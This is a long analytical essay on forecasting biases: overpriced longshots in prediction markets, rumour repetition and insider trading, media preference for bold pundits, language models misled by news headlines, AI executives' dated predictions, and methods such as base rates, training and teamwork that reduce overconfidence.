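On Kalshi, a US betting exchange, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "No" contract does the reverse. If "Yes" costs 5 cents, people usually read the price as a 5% chance. Favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of such prices to overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes (longshots) and understate the chances of likely ones (favourites). Researchers first documented it in horse racing in the 1940s.

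In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. They collected each contract's final price and any available prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier, for a total of 313,972 prices across the "Yes" and "No" sides. On average, people who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost more than 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

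The errors look much smaller in percentage points. A line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all the "Yes" prices implies that contracts costing 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time and contracts costing 95 cents about 96.5%. Both prices are off by only about 1.5 percentage points, but a buyer at 5 cents pays almost 50% more than the contract is worth, and anyone who reads the price as a probability overstates the event's chances by the same proportion. Part of the distortion in the cheapest contracts arises because Kalshi's prices are in whole cents, so a contract on an event with a one-in-10,000 chance can't trade below 1 cent.

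The favourite-longshot bias appeared in every year that Bürgi and colleagues studied, though it was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. Prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, showed no such bias. Lionel Page found that in the last 15 minutes of a match, traders on InTrade, a now-closed exchange, overpriced sports teams that were about to lose, as if they overestimated the chance of a late comeback. Kalshi's cheap contracts also did especially badly on their final day.

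### Misjudgement and other causes

A price that is too high doesn't prove that anyone has misjudged the probability. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders bet all their money on the side they prefer. In that model, the average belief behind a price of *p* can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², so a price of 10 cents could reflect an average belief anywhere from 1% to 19%. In later models with more cautious traders, the price is closer to the average belief, but only under particular assumptions about how people bet.

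Betting markets can also overprice rare events because bets tie up traders' money. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within a year and traders can earn 5% interest elsewhere. A "No" contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in a year, so it is worth about 90.5 cents today. Traders who want at least a 5% return won't pay more than that for "No". Since the prices of "Yes" and "No" add up to $1, they also won't sell "Yes" for less than about 9.5 cents. A few optimists can therefore keep the price of "Yes" at almost twice the true probability, because other traders would earn no more than ordinary interest by betting against them.

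This fits a 2013 study of InTrade by Page and Clemen, as summarised by Bürgi and colleagues. The study found that prices were too high for longshots and too low for favourites long before a market closed, but found no significant bias close to the deadline. The same reasoning can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi, because Bürgi and colleagues looked at prices from no more than ten days before a market closed, and ten days' interest at 5% a year on a 95-cent contract is about an eighth of a cent.

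Extinction is an extreme case of the payment problem, because nobody could collect on a winning bet. A trader who was sure that humanity was about to die out would still have no reason to buy "Yes". Zucker notes a similar difficulty on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points and reputation instead of money.

Fees are easier to rule out as the main cause. In the period studied, Kalshi charged fees only to "takers", who accepted an offer that someone else had posted. "Makers", who posted offers and waited, paid no fees and still lost money on cheap contracts. Over all prices, makers lost 10% on the average contract and takers 31%. Fees did make takers' losses on longshots worse. The fee was 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price. At both 5 cents and 95 cents this comes to a third of a cent, which is almost 7% of the lower price but less than half a percent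 of the higher one.

Such averages make traders as a group look worse off than they were, because each contract counts equally whatever it cost. If one person buys "Yes" for 5 cents and another buys "No" for 95 cents, and the event doesn't happen, the first loses 100% and the second gains about 5%. The average return is −47%, although the second person gained the same 5 cents that the first lost.

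Thin trading also makes prices less precise. Six days before the US inflation figures for April 2025 came out, a Kalshi trader could buy "Yes" on a rise of more than 0.3% for 32 cents or "No" for 72 cents. Together these cost $1.04, so the prices were consistent with any probability between 28% and 32%. A four-cent gap matters little at that level but a great deal for an event with a 2% chance. Half of the contracts in the study drew less than about $9,000 in bets. But Bürgi and colleagues found the bias at every level of trading volume. It was strongest in the fifth of markets with the least trading and varied little among the rest.

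What remains is probably misjudgement. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about each event and choose whether to make or take offers. They let the average belief lie slightly too close to 50%:

average belief = true probability + β × (50% − true probability)

With β at about 0.09, the model reproduced the losses of both makers and takers. At that value, traders believe on average that an event with a true chance of 5% has a chance of about 9%. Without this error (β = 0), makers should have earned their best returns on cheap contracts, because they would have been trading with overexcited takers, but they lost money on them. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked the traders what they believed, and some people may buy longshots for the thrill, as they buy lottery tickets. In a 2010 study of horse racing, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers compared simple bets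 with bets on combinations of horses and concluded that misjudgement explained the prices better than a taste for risk.

Professional investors haven't removed the bias, possibly because exploiting it is risky and hard to do at scale. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%, often within days, but the standard deviation of that return was 33%, and few markets were large enough for big investments. Many traders may also have been unaware of the pattern, in which case publishing it could make it disappear.

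### Political prices

The results are less clear for political contracts, where Bürgi and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a contract's price and its pricing error. Their estimates suggest that cheap "Yes" contracts were overpriced by almost two cents, while expensive ones were priced about right. A general lean towards "Yes" would explain this just as well as a favourite-longshot bias.

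Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a much stronger bias. He used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, and measured calibration with a single number, *b*:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

If *b* is 1 and *a* is zero, prices match frequencies. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot pattern. If *b* is below 1, they are too extreme. The table shows what some of Le's estimates imply for a cheap contract and a fairly expensive one, ignoring any general lean towards "Yes" or "No".

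| Market and time before closing | *b* | Chance at a price of 10 cents | Chance at a price of 70 cents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Politics, Kalshi, two days to a month | 1.83 | 2% | 83% |
| Politics, Polymarket, average | 1.31 | 5% | 75% |
| Sports, Kalshi, more than a month | 1.74 | 2% | 81% |
| Sports, Kalshi, one to two days | 1.08 | 9% | 71% |
| Weather, Kalshi, last hour | 0.69 | 18% | 64% |

The bias generally grew with the time left, as Page and Clemen had found and as one would expect when bets tie up money. But political prices on Kalshi were also too close to 50% in the last day, when the lost interest is negligible. Le suggests that committed supporters of opposing sides bet heavily against each other and keep the price near the middle. Consistent with this, he found that large political trades on Kalshi were further from the truth than small ones. The difference was much smaller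 on Polymarket and could have been chance. Longshots are not always overpriced, since weather prices were too far from 50% shortly before closing, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest forecast.

Differences in method may explain why Le found so much more bias in politics. He left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, though two-thirds of the prices in the other study were in or near those ranges, and he included trades made months ahead. He also analysed individual trades, so heavily traded contracts counted for more. Many of those contracts were about the 2024 US presidential election. Donald Trump won all seven closely contested states, so dozens of related contracts resolved together. If traders had made him a slight favourite in most of them, his wins would make prices look too close to 50% even if they had been reasonable. Polymarket's traders bet on the same election,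 so the similar result there is only partly independent confirmation.

Zucker's claim that events priced at 70% on these exchanges happen about 70% of the time is therefore roughly right for sport in the final days, but it may be quite wrong for politics. Le's political category consists largely of elections and US government policy, so it provides little evidence about wars and coups, which are rarer and give traders fewer polls to go on.

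In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Oliver Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi evaluate a real-money market on geopolitical events from 2023 and 2024, which they describe as the first evidence of how accurate such a market is. They compare it with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities without trading. Polls have no fees and nobody's money is tied up, so this kind of comparison can help separate misjudgement from the effects of market mechanics. If longshots are overrated in both, the forecasters' judgement is probably at fault, but if they are overrated only in the market, its mechanics are the more likely cause.

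### "Nothing ever happens"

Even if people overrate dramatic outcomes, a forecaster can do better than assuming that "nothing ever happens". Most forecasting questions resolve "No", so this assumption is usually right. In the US intelligence tournament, a forecaster who gave every change a 0% chance would have been right 81% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Giving every change the base rate of 19% would have scored 0.15, without requiring any knowledge of the individual questions.

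The rule's main weakness is that it treats every case alike. On the 25-year nuclear questions from 1988 and 1997, its Brier score would have been 0.12, worse than the 0.05 scored by specialists, who could distinguish between countries such as Pakistan and Sweden. It also fails when a quantity is already rising, as AI test scores were.

A long run of correct forecasts is weak evidence that always betting on "No" is safe. Suppose a trader keeps buying "No" at 95 cents. Each win earns 5 cents and each loss costs 95, so one loss wipes out the gains from 19 wins. If "No" wins 98% of the time, the trader makes an average of about 3 cents a contract. If it wins only 90% of the time, the trader loses 5 cents a contract but still has a 12% chance of winning the first 20 bets.

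Outside a market, the loss from failing to predict a rare event can be far larger than the gain from being right. For example, a company might have a factory in a country where civil war has a 2% chance of breaking out each year and would cost the company $200 million. It could avoid that loss by keeping a second site ready for $1 million a year. A manager who advises against the second site because "nothing ever happens" will be right in about 49 years out of 50, and will save the company $1 million each time. But the expected loss from war is $4 million a year, so the advice is bad even though it is nearly always correct, and the second site is worth paying for even if the manager is right that war is unlikely.

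Zucker argues that individuals have good reason to follow the rule anyway. Someone who warns of a disaster that doesn't come loses credibility at once, while everyone shares the harm of being unprepared. His example is Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who wrote early about the unknowns of Covid-19. In early February 2020 she told her family to plan for quarantine, but she was more guarded in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. If others did the same, published forecasts from that month understate what informed people feared.

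The same caution can improve forecasters' scores when a rare event doesn't happen. On nuclear war, the 1997 specialists had an average Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others (lower is better), because no war broke out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

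Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes instead. It is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance gets 0.9998, which is hardly any worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second forecaster's score is twice as bad.

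This gives forecasters a reason not to call a small risk zero, but only if the event happens or they take seriously the possibility that it will. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without a war. The forecaster who said 0.01% every year would then have the better record on both measures.

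## Rumours, leaks and interested sources

A forecaster can reason well about probabilities and still go wrong because the reports behind the forecast are less reliable than they seem. Most rumours are about change, such as a takeover, a coup or a new AI model, so people who trust rumours too much will usually expect too much change.

### One report counted three times

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. A news site then reports that it is going to happen, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The forecaster should multiply the odds by three, which gives 3:9, or 25%.

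Two more outlets then carry the story. If all three had found it independently, the odds would be 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 9, or 27:9, and the probability would be 75%. But if the second and third outlets only repeated the first, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so their reports add no evidence and the probability is still 25%.

Most real cases lie in between, because an outlet that repeats a story may check part of it. If each repetition is 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability of the claim rises to about 32%.

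A claim can also become stronger as outlets repeat it. An official says that the government is considering a new tariff, one outlet reports that the tariff is likely, and another reports it as already decided. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the government is considering the tariff, a 40% chance that it then approves it, and a 50% chance that an approved tariff takes effect before the forecast's deadline. The chance that the tariff takes effect in time is only 12%, even though the original report was probably accurate.

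In a recent example of repetition, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised separate news items from The Verge, Ars Technica and Willison, within six days in November 2026, about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. All three items go back to one mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had found the proof with the help of Claude, the company's own model. Ars Technica added its own judgement that the proof "seems to be solid", so its article is some further evidence. Unlike the sources of most rumours, the mathematician also published formalised arguments that other people can check by computer.

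### Merger rumours

Takeovers are a good subject for measuring how reliable rumours are, because a company either receives a bid or doesn't. Ahern and Sosyura, in *Rumor Has It*, searched newspapers from 2000 to 2011 for takeover rumours and followed the citations in each article back to the first report. They found 501 rumours in 2,142 articles, so the average rumour appeared in just over four articles but had only one original report. In 92% of cases, that report relied on an anonymous source.

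A third of the rumoured targets received a public bid within a year, and 16% did within a month. Only 15% of the rumours named the right bidder, and 8% both named the right bidder and came true within a month. This scoring is slightly harsh, because a newspaper that correctly reported secret talks gets no credit if the talks failed.

Takeover rumours about well-known companies came true less often than other takeover rumours. About 16% of the rumoured targets owned one of the world's most valuable brands, compared with less than 1% of companies that received bids. Ahern and Sosyura think newspapers accept weaker stories when more readers will care about them. Rumours were more likely to come true when the article gave a price, discussed possible bidders or described advanced negotiations, and less likely when it used many words such as "maybe" and "appears". Older journalists and those who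 specialised in the industry were right more often. A newspaper's circulation made no clear difference.

Investors could partly tell true rumours from false ones. On the day of the first report, the target's share price rose by almost 7% more than the market if the rumour later came true, and by 3% if it didn't. The average rise was 4.3%, and prices then fell back by 1.4% over the next ten days, so about a third of the first day's gain was overreaction.

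These figures give a rough estimate of how likely investors thought a bid was. Shareholders in a target typically gain 15% to 20% when a bid arrives. Prices had already risen by about 3% in the 20 days before the report, bringing the total rise to 7.3%. If all of that rise reflected the chance of a 17.5% gain from a bid, investors put the chance at about 42%. After the fall, the same calculation gives 34%, almost exactly the share of rumours that came true. Some of the earlier rise may have had other causes, so the close match is partly luck.

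Investors overrated the rumours but were right to take them seriously. If an ordinary large company has a 4% chance of receiving a bid in a given year, a rumour that raises the chance to 33% multiplies the odds by 12. Ignoring every merger rumour because most are false would have been a much bigger mistake than overrating them.

### Language models that read the news

Language models used for forecasting usually search the news first. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested whether this helps. They gave four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) 150 prediction-market questions from the first seven months of 2025. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten news extracts from before the date of the question. The next table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, both as an average of the four models and for GPT-5, the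 newest.

| Subject | All four, no news | All four, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

News improved the models' forecasts on finance and sports but worsened them on technology and entertainment, possibly because sports and financial news consists largely of results and prices, while technology and entertainment news contains more speculation about what companies and celebrities will do next. But each subject had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's score by four percentage points, and on average the models got only two or three fewer technology questions right with news.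 The four models also answered the same questions, so one misleading set of articles could have hurt them all.

GPT-5 answered five more questions correctly with the news than without it, and did no worse on any subject. The other three models each answered three to six fewer correctly. This could mean that better models are less easily misled, but a difference of five questions out of 150 could also be chance.

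Karkar and Chopra describe a model that relied on a rumour when asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered "No" with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. With headlines from late April and May that described a rise to 150% as "likely", it answered "Yes" with 65% confidence. If those percentages refer to the answers given, its estimated probability of the tariff rose from 15% to 65%, and the odds grew about tenfold. The headlines described only a possibility, and the tariff did not go above 150% by the deadline.

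The same set of examples includes two errors unrelated to rumours. One model changed a correct answer about the stock market after reading that the S&P 500 index was setting records. Another was asked whether applications to MATS, a recurring academic programme, would open in March, and after reading the search results it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show.

Karkar and Chopra did not count how often each error occurred, so their study shows that rumours can mislead models but not how much of the lost accuracy is due to rumours. The probabilities they report are also hard to use. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right from memory, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40 (lower is better). A forecaster who is right that often can't score worse than 0.34 if each probability is on the same side of 50% as the yes-or-no answer. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 sometimes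 gave its confidence in "No" when the scoring required the probability of "Yes".

Forecasting systems have improved a great deal since the models in the study. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found the best systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. These systems read the news, so reading it can't be harming their forecasts much overall. They could still be prone to believing rumours and get a good total score, because only a small share of questions depend on one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the leading systems, reports that AI agents are still sometimes too confident in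 their own reasoning.

### A superconductor and a language model

On 22 July 2023, researchers in South Korea posted two papers about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed it was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, which would have been a major discovery in physics. Earlier claims of this kind had failed, so forecasters should have started with a low probability that this one was true.

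Over the next ten days, several developments looked like confirmation. On 31 July a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted a computer simulation in which LK-99 had some features found in known superconductors. On 1 August researchers in Wuhan released a video of a tiny flake rising above a magnet. Prices on prediction markets jumped, then collapsed over the following weeks as more laboratories reported failures. By mid-August researchers had found ordinary explanations for the main results. The samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 degrees Celsius, and a laboratory in Stuttgart made pure crystals and found that they were insulators.

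Unlike the outlets in the earlier example, the simulation and the video came from separate groups, but both were nearly as likely if the claim was false. Many materials that don't superconduct have similar features in simulations, and ordinary magnetism can make a small flake stand up or float. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and sees three such signs. The probability rises to 59% if each sign is three times as likely when the claim is true, but only to 8% if each is 1.2 times as likely.

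Rumours about GPT-5 went on for more than two years. In March 2023 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had been told the model would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to reach human-level intelligence. The next month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In March 2024 Business Insider cited unnamed sources who expected a release in the middle of that year. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the wait after the 2024 report was at least three times as long as its sources had expected.

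The rumours were right that there would be a GPT-5, but nobody had much reason to doubt that. Their only informative claim was the date, which was wrong. A leak can also be more accurate than the official response to it. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December. Altman dismissed this as "fake news", but the company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about two months later than reported. A forecaster who believed the denial would have been further off. The change of name also makes such rumours hard to score, since a question about "GPT-5" and one about "OpenAI's next large model" would have resolved at different times.

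### When somebody does know

Informal sources sometimes have information that experts lack. In June 2025, when President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East specialists thought it unlikely. Prediction markets put the chance of a strike that week at 58%, according to an article in Asterisk (2026) that cites the Council on Foreign Relations. American bombers attacked within days.

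The price doesn't prove that anyone traded on secrets. Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week, and the movements of American aircraft were partly public. Traders may have done better than the specialists just by paying attention to both. This is also a single case, picked because the market was right. In the same article, the head of FutureSearch mentions a Kalshi market on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 Covid-19 cases in the last week of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, that market was trading at 3%, and it resolved "Yes".

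The evidence that some traders have inside information is stronger. Shortly before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone using a recently opened Polymarket account bet roughly $30,000 that he would lose power, and made more than $400,000. In February Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations. Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

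An insider's bet helps other forecasters only if it moves the price. The winnings from the Maduro bet imply that the trader paid an average of about 7 cents a contract. Even if the trader knew about the raid, other people were selling at a price that made Maduro's fall look very unlikely. Insiders have reason to buy quietly, because a sudden jump in the price would make the rest of their bet more expensive and draw attention to them.

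When a price jumps without any news, outsiders have to guess why. Suppose an event had a 10% chance before the jump. If one such jump in five comes from someone who knows the event will happen, and the others come from traders following an empty rumour, outsiders should raise their estimate to 28% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%). If only one in 20 comes from an insider, they should raise it to 14.5%. The size of the jump matters less than how often similar jumps have proved correct.

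Prediction market prices can also repeat what is already in the news. An article in Asterisk notes that news organisations increasingly quote Polymarket, whose traders read the news. If a report pushes a price from 10 to 25 cents and a journalist then cites the price as a sign that the report is true, readers have seen the same evidence twice. The article found no news stories for which a prediction market was the original source, because a story has to be quite big before enough people trade on it. It also judged the markets on AI too poor to be useful. Some of them settle each week according to which model ranks highest on a website where users vote.

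### Who gets quoted

Most people hear forecasts from experts chosen by journalists. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton to imagine a television producer with two specialists on Saudi Arabia. One is sure there will be a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes pressures on both sides and thinks the status quo will probably continue. The producer will pick the first, Tetlock said, although confident pundits are worse forecasters on average. In an article for The Jerusalem Post, he called "boom and doom pundits" the most reliable over-claimers.

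*Expert Political Judgment* reports modest correlations between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight (0.28) and between balanced thinking and being less overconfident (0.37). A correlation of 0.28 means that one trait accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other, so plenty of cautious experts appear on television. Tetlock also thought that the influence went both ways, with journalists looking for confident experts and those experts seeking media attention.

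A preference for guests who make bold forecasts can distort what the public hears. Suppose 90 out of 100 specialists give a coup a 5% chance and the other ten give it 40%. The average is 8.5%. If programmes are ten times as likely to invite each of the ten as each of the others, more than half of the guests will have said 40%, and the average forecast on air will be about 23%. Choosing the boldest specialists biases the forecasts on air towards change, even if the specialists' disagreement was only random error.

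A famous success is also a poor reason to choose a forecaster. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. Their evidence includes a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists, who forecast growth, unemployment and inflation every six months. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang took the survey's forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst record.

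In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang argues that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who do tend to overreact to their signals. Suppose an extreme outcome occurs in five of 100 periods. A careful forecaster predicts one twice and is right once, while a reckless forecaster predicts one 40 times and is right four times. Counting misses as well as false alarms, the reckless forecaster makes 37 mistakes and the careful one makes five. But if newspapers interview whoever predicted the last extreme outcome, they will usually interview the reckless forecaster.

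The three years of survey data contained no recession, so they can't show whether the same economists would have been useful before the financial crisis of 2008. FT Alphaville defends the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 that falling house prices would cause wider financial damage. It says his argument was worth hearing even if he had been wrong about how bad things would get, but it also jokes about his habit of giving dramatic events a 40% chance. A forecaster who says 40% can claim credit if the event happens and, if it doesn't, can point out that the forecast called it less likely than not.

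Denrell and Fang's result depends on extreme outcomes being rare. On AI benchmarks, results far above the consensus forecast have been common since 2024, and the forecasters who looked extreme have often been more accurate. Eric Schmidt's forecast about a Millennium problem seems to have come true, but a single success is weak evidence that his next forecast will be good.

### What AI company leaders predicted

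The heads of AI companies are the most quoted forecasters of AI progress, and they benefit if people believe them. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard their claims about human-level AI as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Some of their claims are too vague for any outcome to prove wrong, such as Altman's statement in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to" human-level AI were coming into view.

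In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported the prediction that week as a threat to programmers' jobs. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction, and the chatbot gave it an F.

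Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction more carefully. It generously took the prediction to be about Anthropic alone, and concluded about seven months after Amodei spoke that it had probably still not come true. By January 2026 individual engineers had reached 90%. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that Claude had written every line of the 49 changes he submitted over two days, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher said that he no longer wrote any code himself, according to Fortune (2026). But the most enthusiastic users are not typical. Anthropic's own figure for the whole company was a little over 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction.

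Amodei was therefore wrong about the date but right that the share would become very large, at least at his own company. His forecast was further off for the industry as a whole, because few firms have adopted the tools as fast as the company that makes them.

The next table lists other dated predictions by company leaders. Two come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines another, Anthropic's official forecast to the US government. Altman's prediction comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

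| Source and date | Prediction | Latest date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
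| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | Not yet due |

Altman's miss is debatable, because companies were already using coding agents in 2025 and he did not say what would count as joining the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger rates only one of its five settled predictions a success, the Olympiad gold medal, and that forecast did not come from a company leader. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail than ordinary ones, and it relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts.

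Todd is kinder to the leaders. He thinks they were the main group to expect too much, but only by a little, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The figure for Anthropic's code roughly fits this rule. So does Aidan McLau's forecast, listed in *2025 in AI predictions*, of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, an OpenAI model solved one about nine months late. Musk's forecast and his promise of a million robotaxis fit less well.

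The same list includes evidence that a willingness to bet does not prove a forecaster is impartial. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have human-level AI by the end of 2025, but it did not. Gary Marcus, who was wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by that date.

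A prediction is weaker evidence when its source has a commercial interest in it, though it may still be true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some level within two years, and the head of an AI company then announces that it will. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when he privately had good reason to believe it, and 60% of the time when he didn't, the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, and the forecaster should raise the probability to 27%. A statement that hurts the company, such as an admission that a model is late, deserves more weight because the company has little reason to make it up.

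Company leaders do have inside information. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they have ordered. This may be why they forecast better than outsiders over a period when progress sped up. Or they may always predict rapid progress, and this time it happened. The record since early 2025 can't show which explanation is right, because progress never slowed in that period, so there was no chance to see whether insiders would say so.

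Todd's rule also becomes much less precise over longer periods. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that Nobel-level AI would arrive in 21 to 24 months. If this can take up to three times as long as the company says, the forecast is compatible with any arrival date from the end of 2026 to early 2031.

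## Methods that reduce the bias

Reading an AI executive's "six months" as six to 18 months is a crude form of recalibration, which adjusts a new forecast for the size of past errors. Researchers have tested more careful corrections, along with training, teamwork and ways of combining forecasts. Most of these methods make forecasts more accurate, but few do much to reduce the tendency to err in one direction. A correction that improves forecasts of world politics can also make forecasts of AI worse.

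### Starting from a base rate

Forecasting courses teach people to find out how often an event has happened in comparable cases before they consider what is special about the case they are forecasting. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether the army will overthrow a certain government within the next 18 months. The table gives invented counts for three comparison classes. The last column shows the 18-month probability for each class, calculated from its yearly rate with the formula for cumulative risk.

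| Comparison class | Coups | Country-years observed | Yearly rate | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All countries | 60 | 3,000 | 2% | 3.0% |
| Countries in the same region | 12 | 200 | 6% | 8.9% |
| This country since independence | 2 | 50 | 4% | 5.9% |

The widest class has the most reliable count, but many of its countries have little in common with this one. The country's own history is more relevant, but it is so short that two coups in 50 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14% a year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a training course that told forecasters to consider several comparison classes before anything specific to the event, and to average when they had several estimates. The average here is about 6%. Forecasters may also unintentionally pick whichever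 class gives the answer they already had in mind. Listing the classes before reading the latest news about the country makes this harder.

The next step is to adjust for evidence about the particular case. Suppose a newspaper reports that officers are plotting, and such a report is three times as likely when a coup is coming as when one isn't. The odds rise from 6:94 to 18:94, which is a probability of 16%. Further reports that only repeat the first should not change the forecast.

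The forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches. After a year without a coup, only six months remain, and at 4% a year the chance of a coup in that time is about 2%. Forecasters who never return to a question miss this correction. Mellers and colleagues report that how often people updated was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

Events that have never happened need a different starting point, because a count of zero gives a rate of zero. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. Another common rule adds half a year of each and gives about 0.6%. Nobody can tell from the data which rule is better, so a base rate of this kind is only a rough guide to the risk.

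Base rates for AI vary even more with the choice of comparison class. Technologies very rarely jump ten years ahead of their trend, but the best score on a new AI benchmark doubles within a year much more often. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, suggests that in AI, the usual winning strategy of making small adjustments to a base rate may do worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data).

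The two strategies overlap, because a forecaster can use the past rate of growth as the base rate. For test scores, this would have produced much more accurate forecasts than assuming no change, but they would still have been too low once progress sped up in 2024. Choosing a better comparison class therefore removes only part of the error.

### Training and teams

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took about an hour and covered comparison classes, averaging and statistical models. It also warned against overconfidence and excessive caution. Team members were strangers, and the organisers encouraged them to explain their forecasts and challenge one another.

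For each group, Moore and colleagues compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. The differences in the last column come from unrounded figures.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
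| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by making people less confident, while teamwork made them more accurate. An hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted throughout the nine-month forecasting season. Teamwork alone reduced overconfidence less, and that reduction could be due to chance. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in the forecasts made with the highest confidence. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, whereas forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

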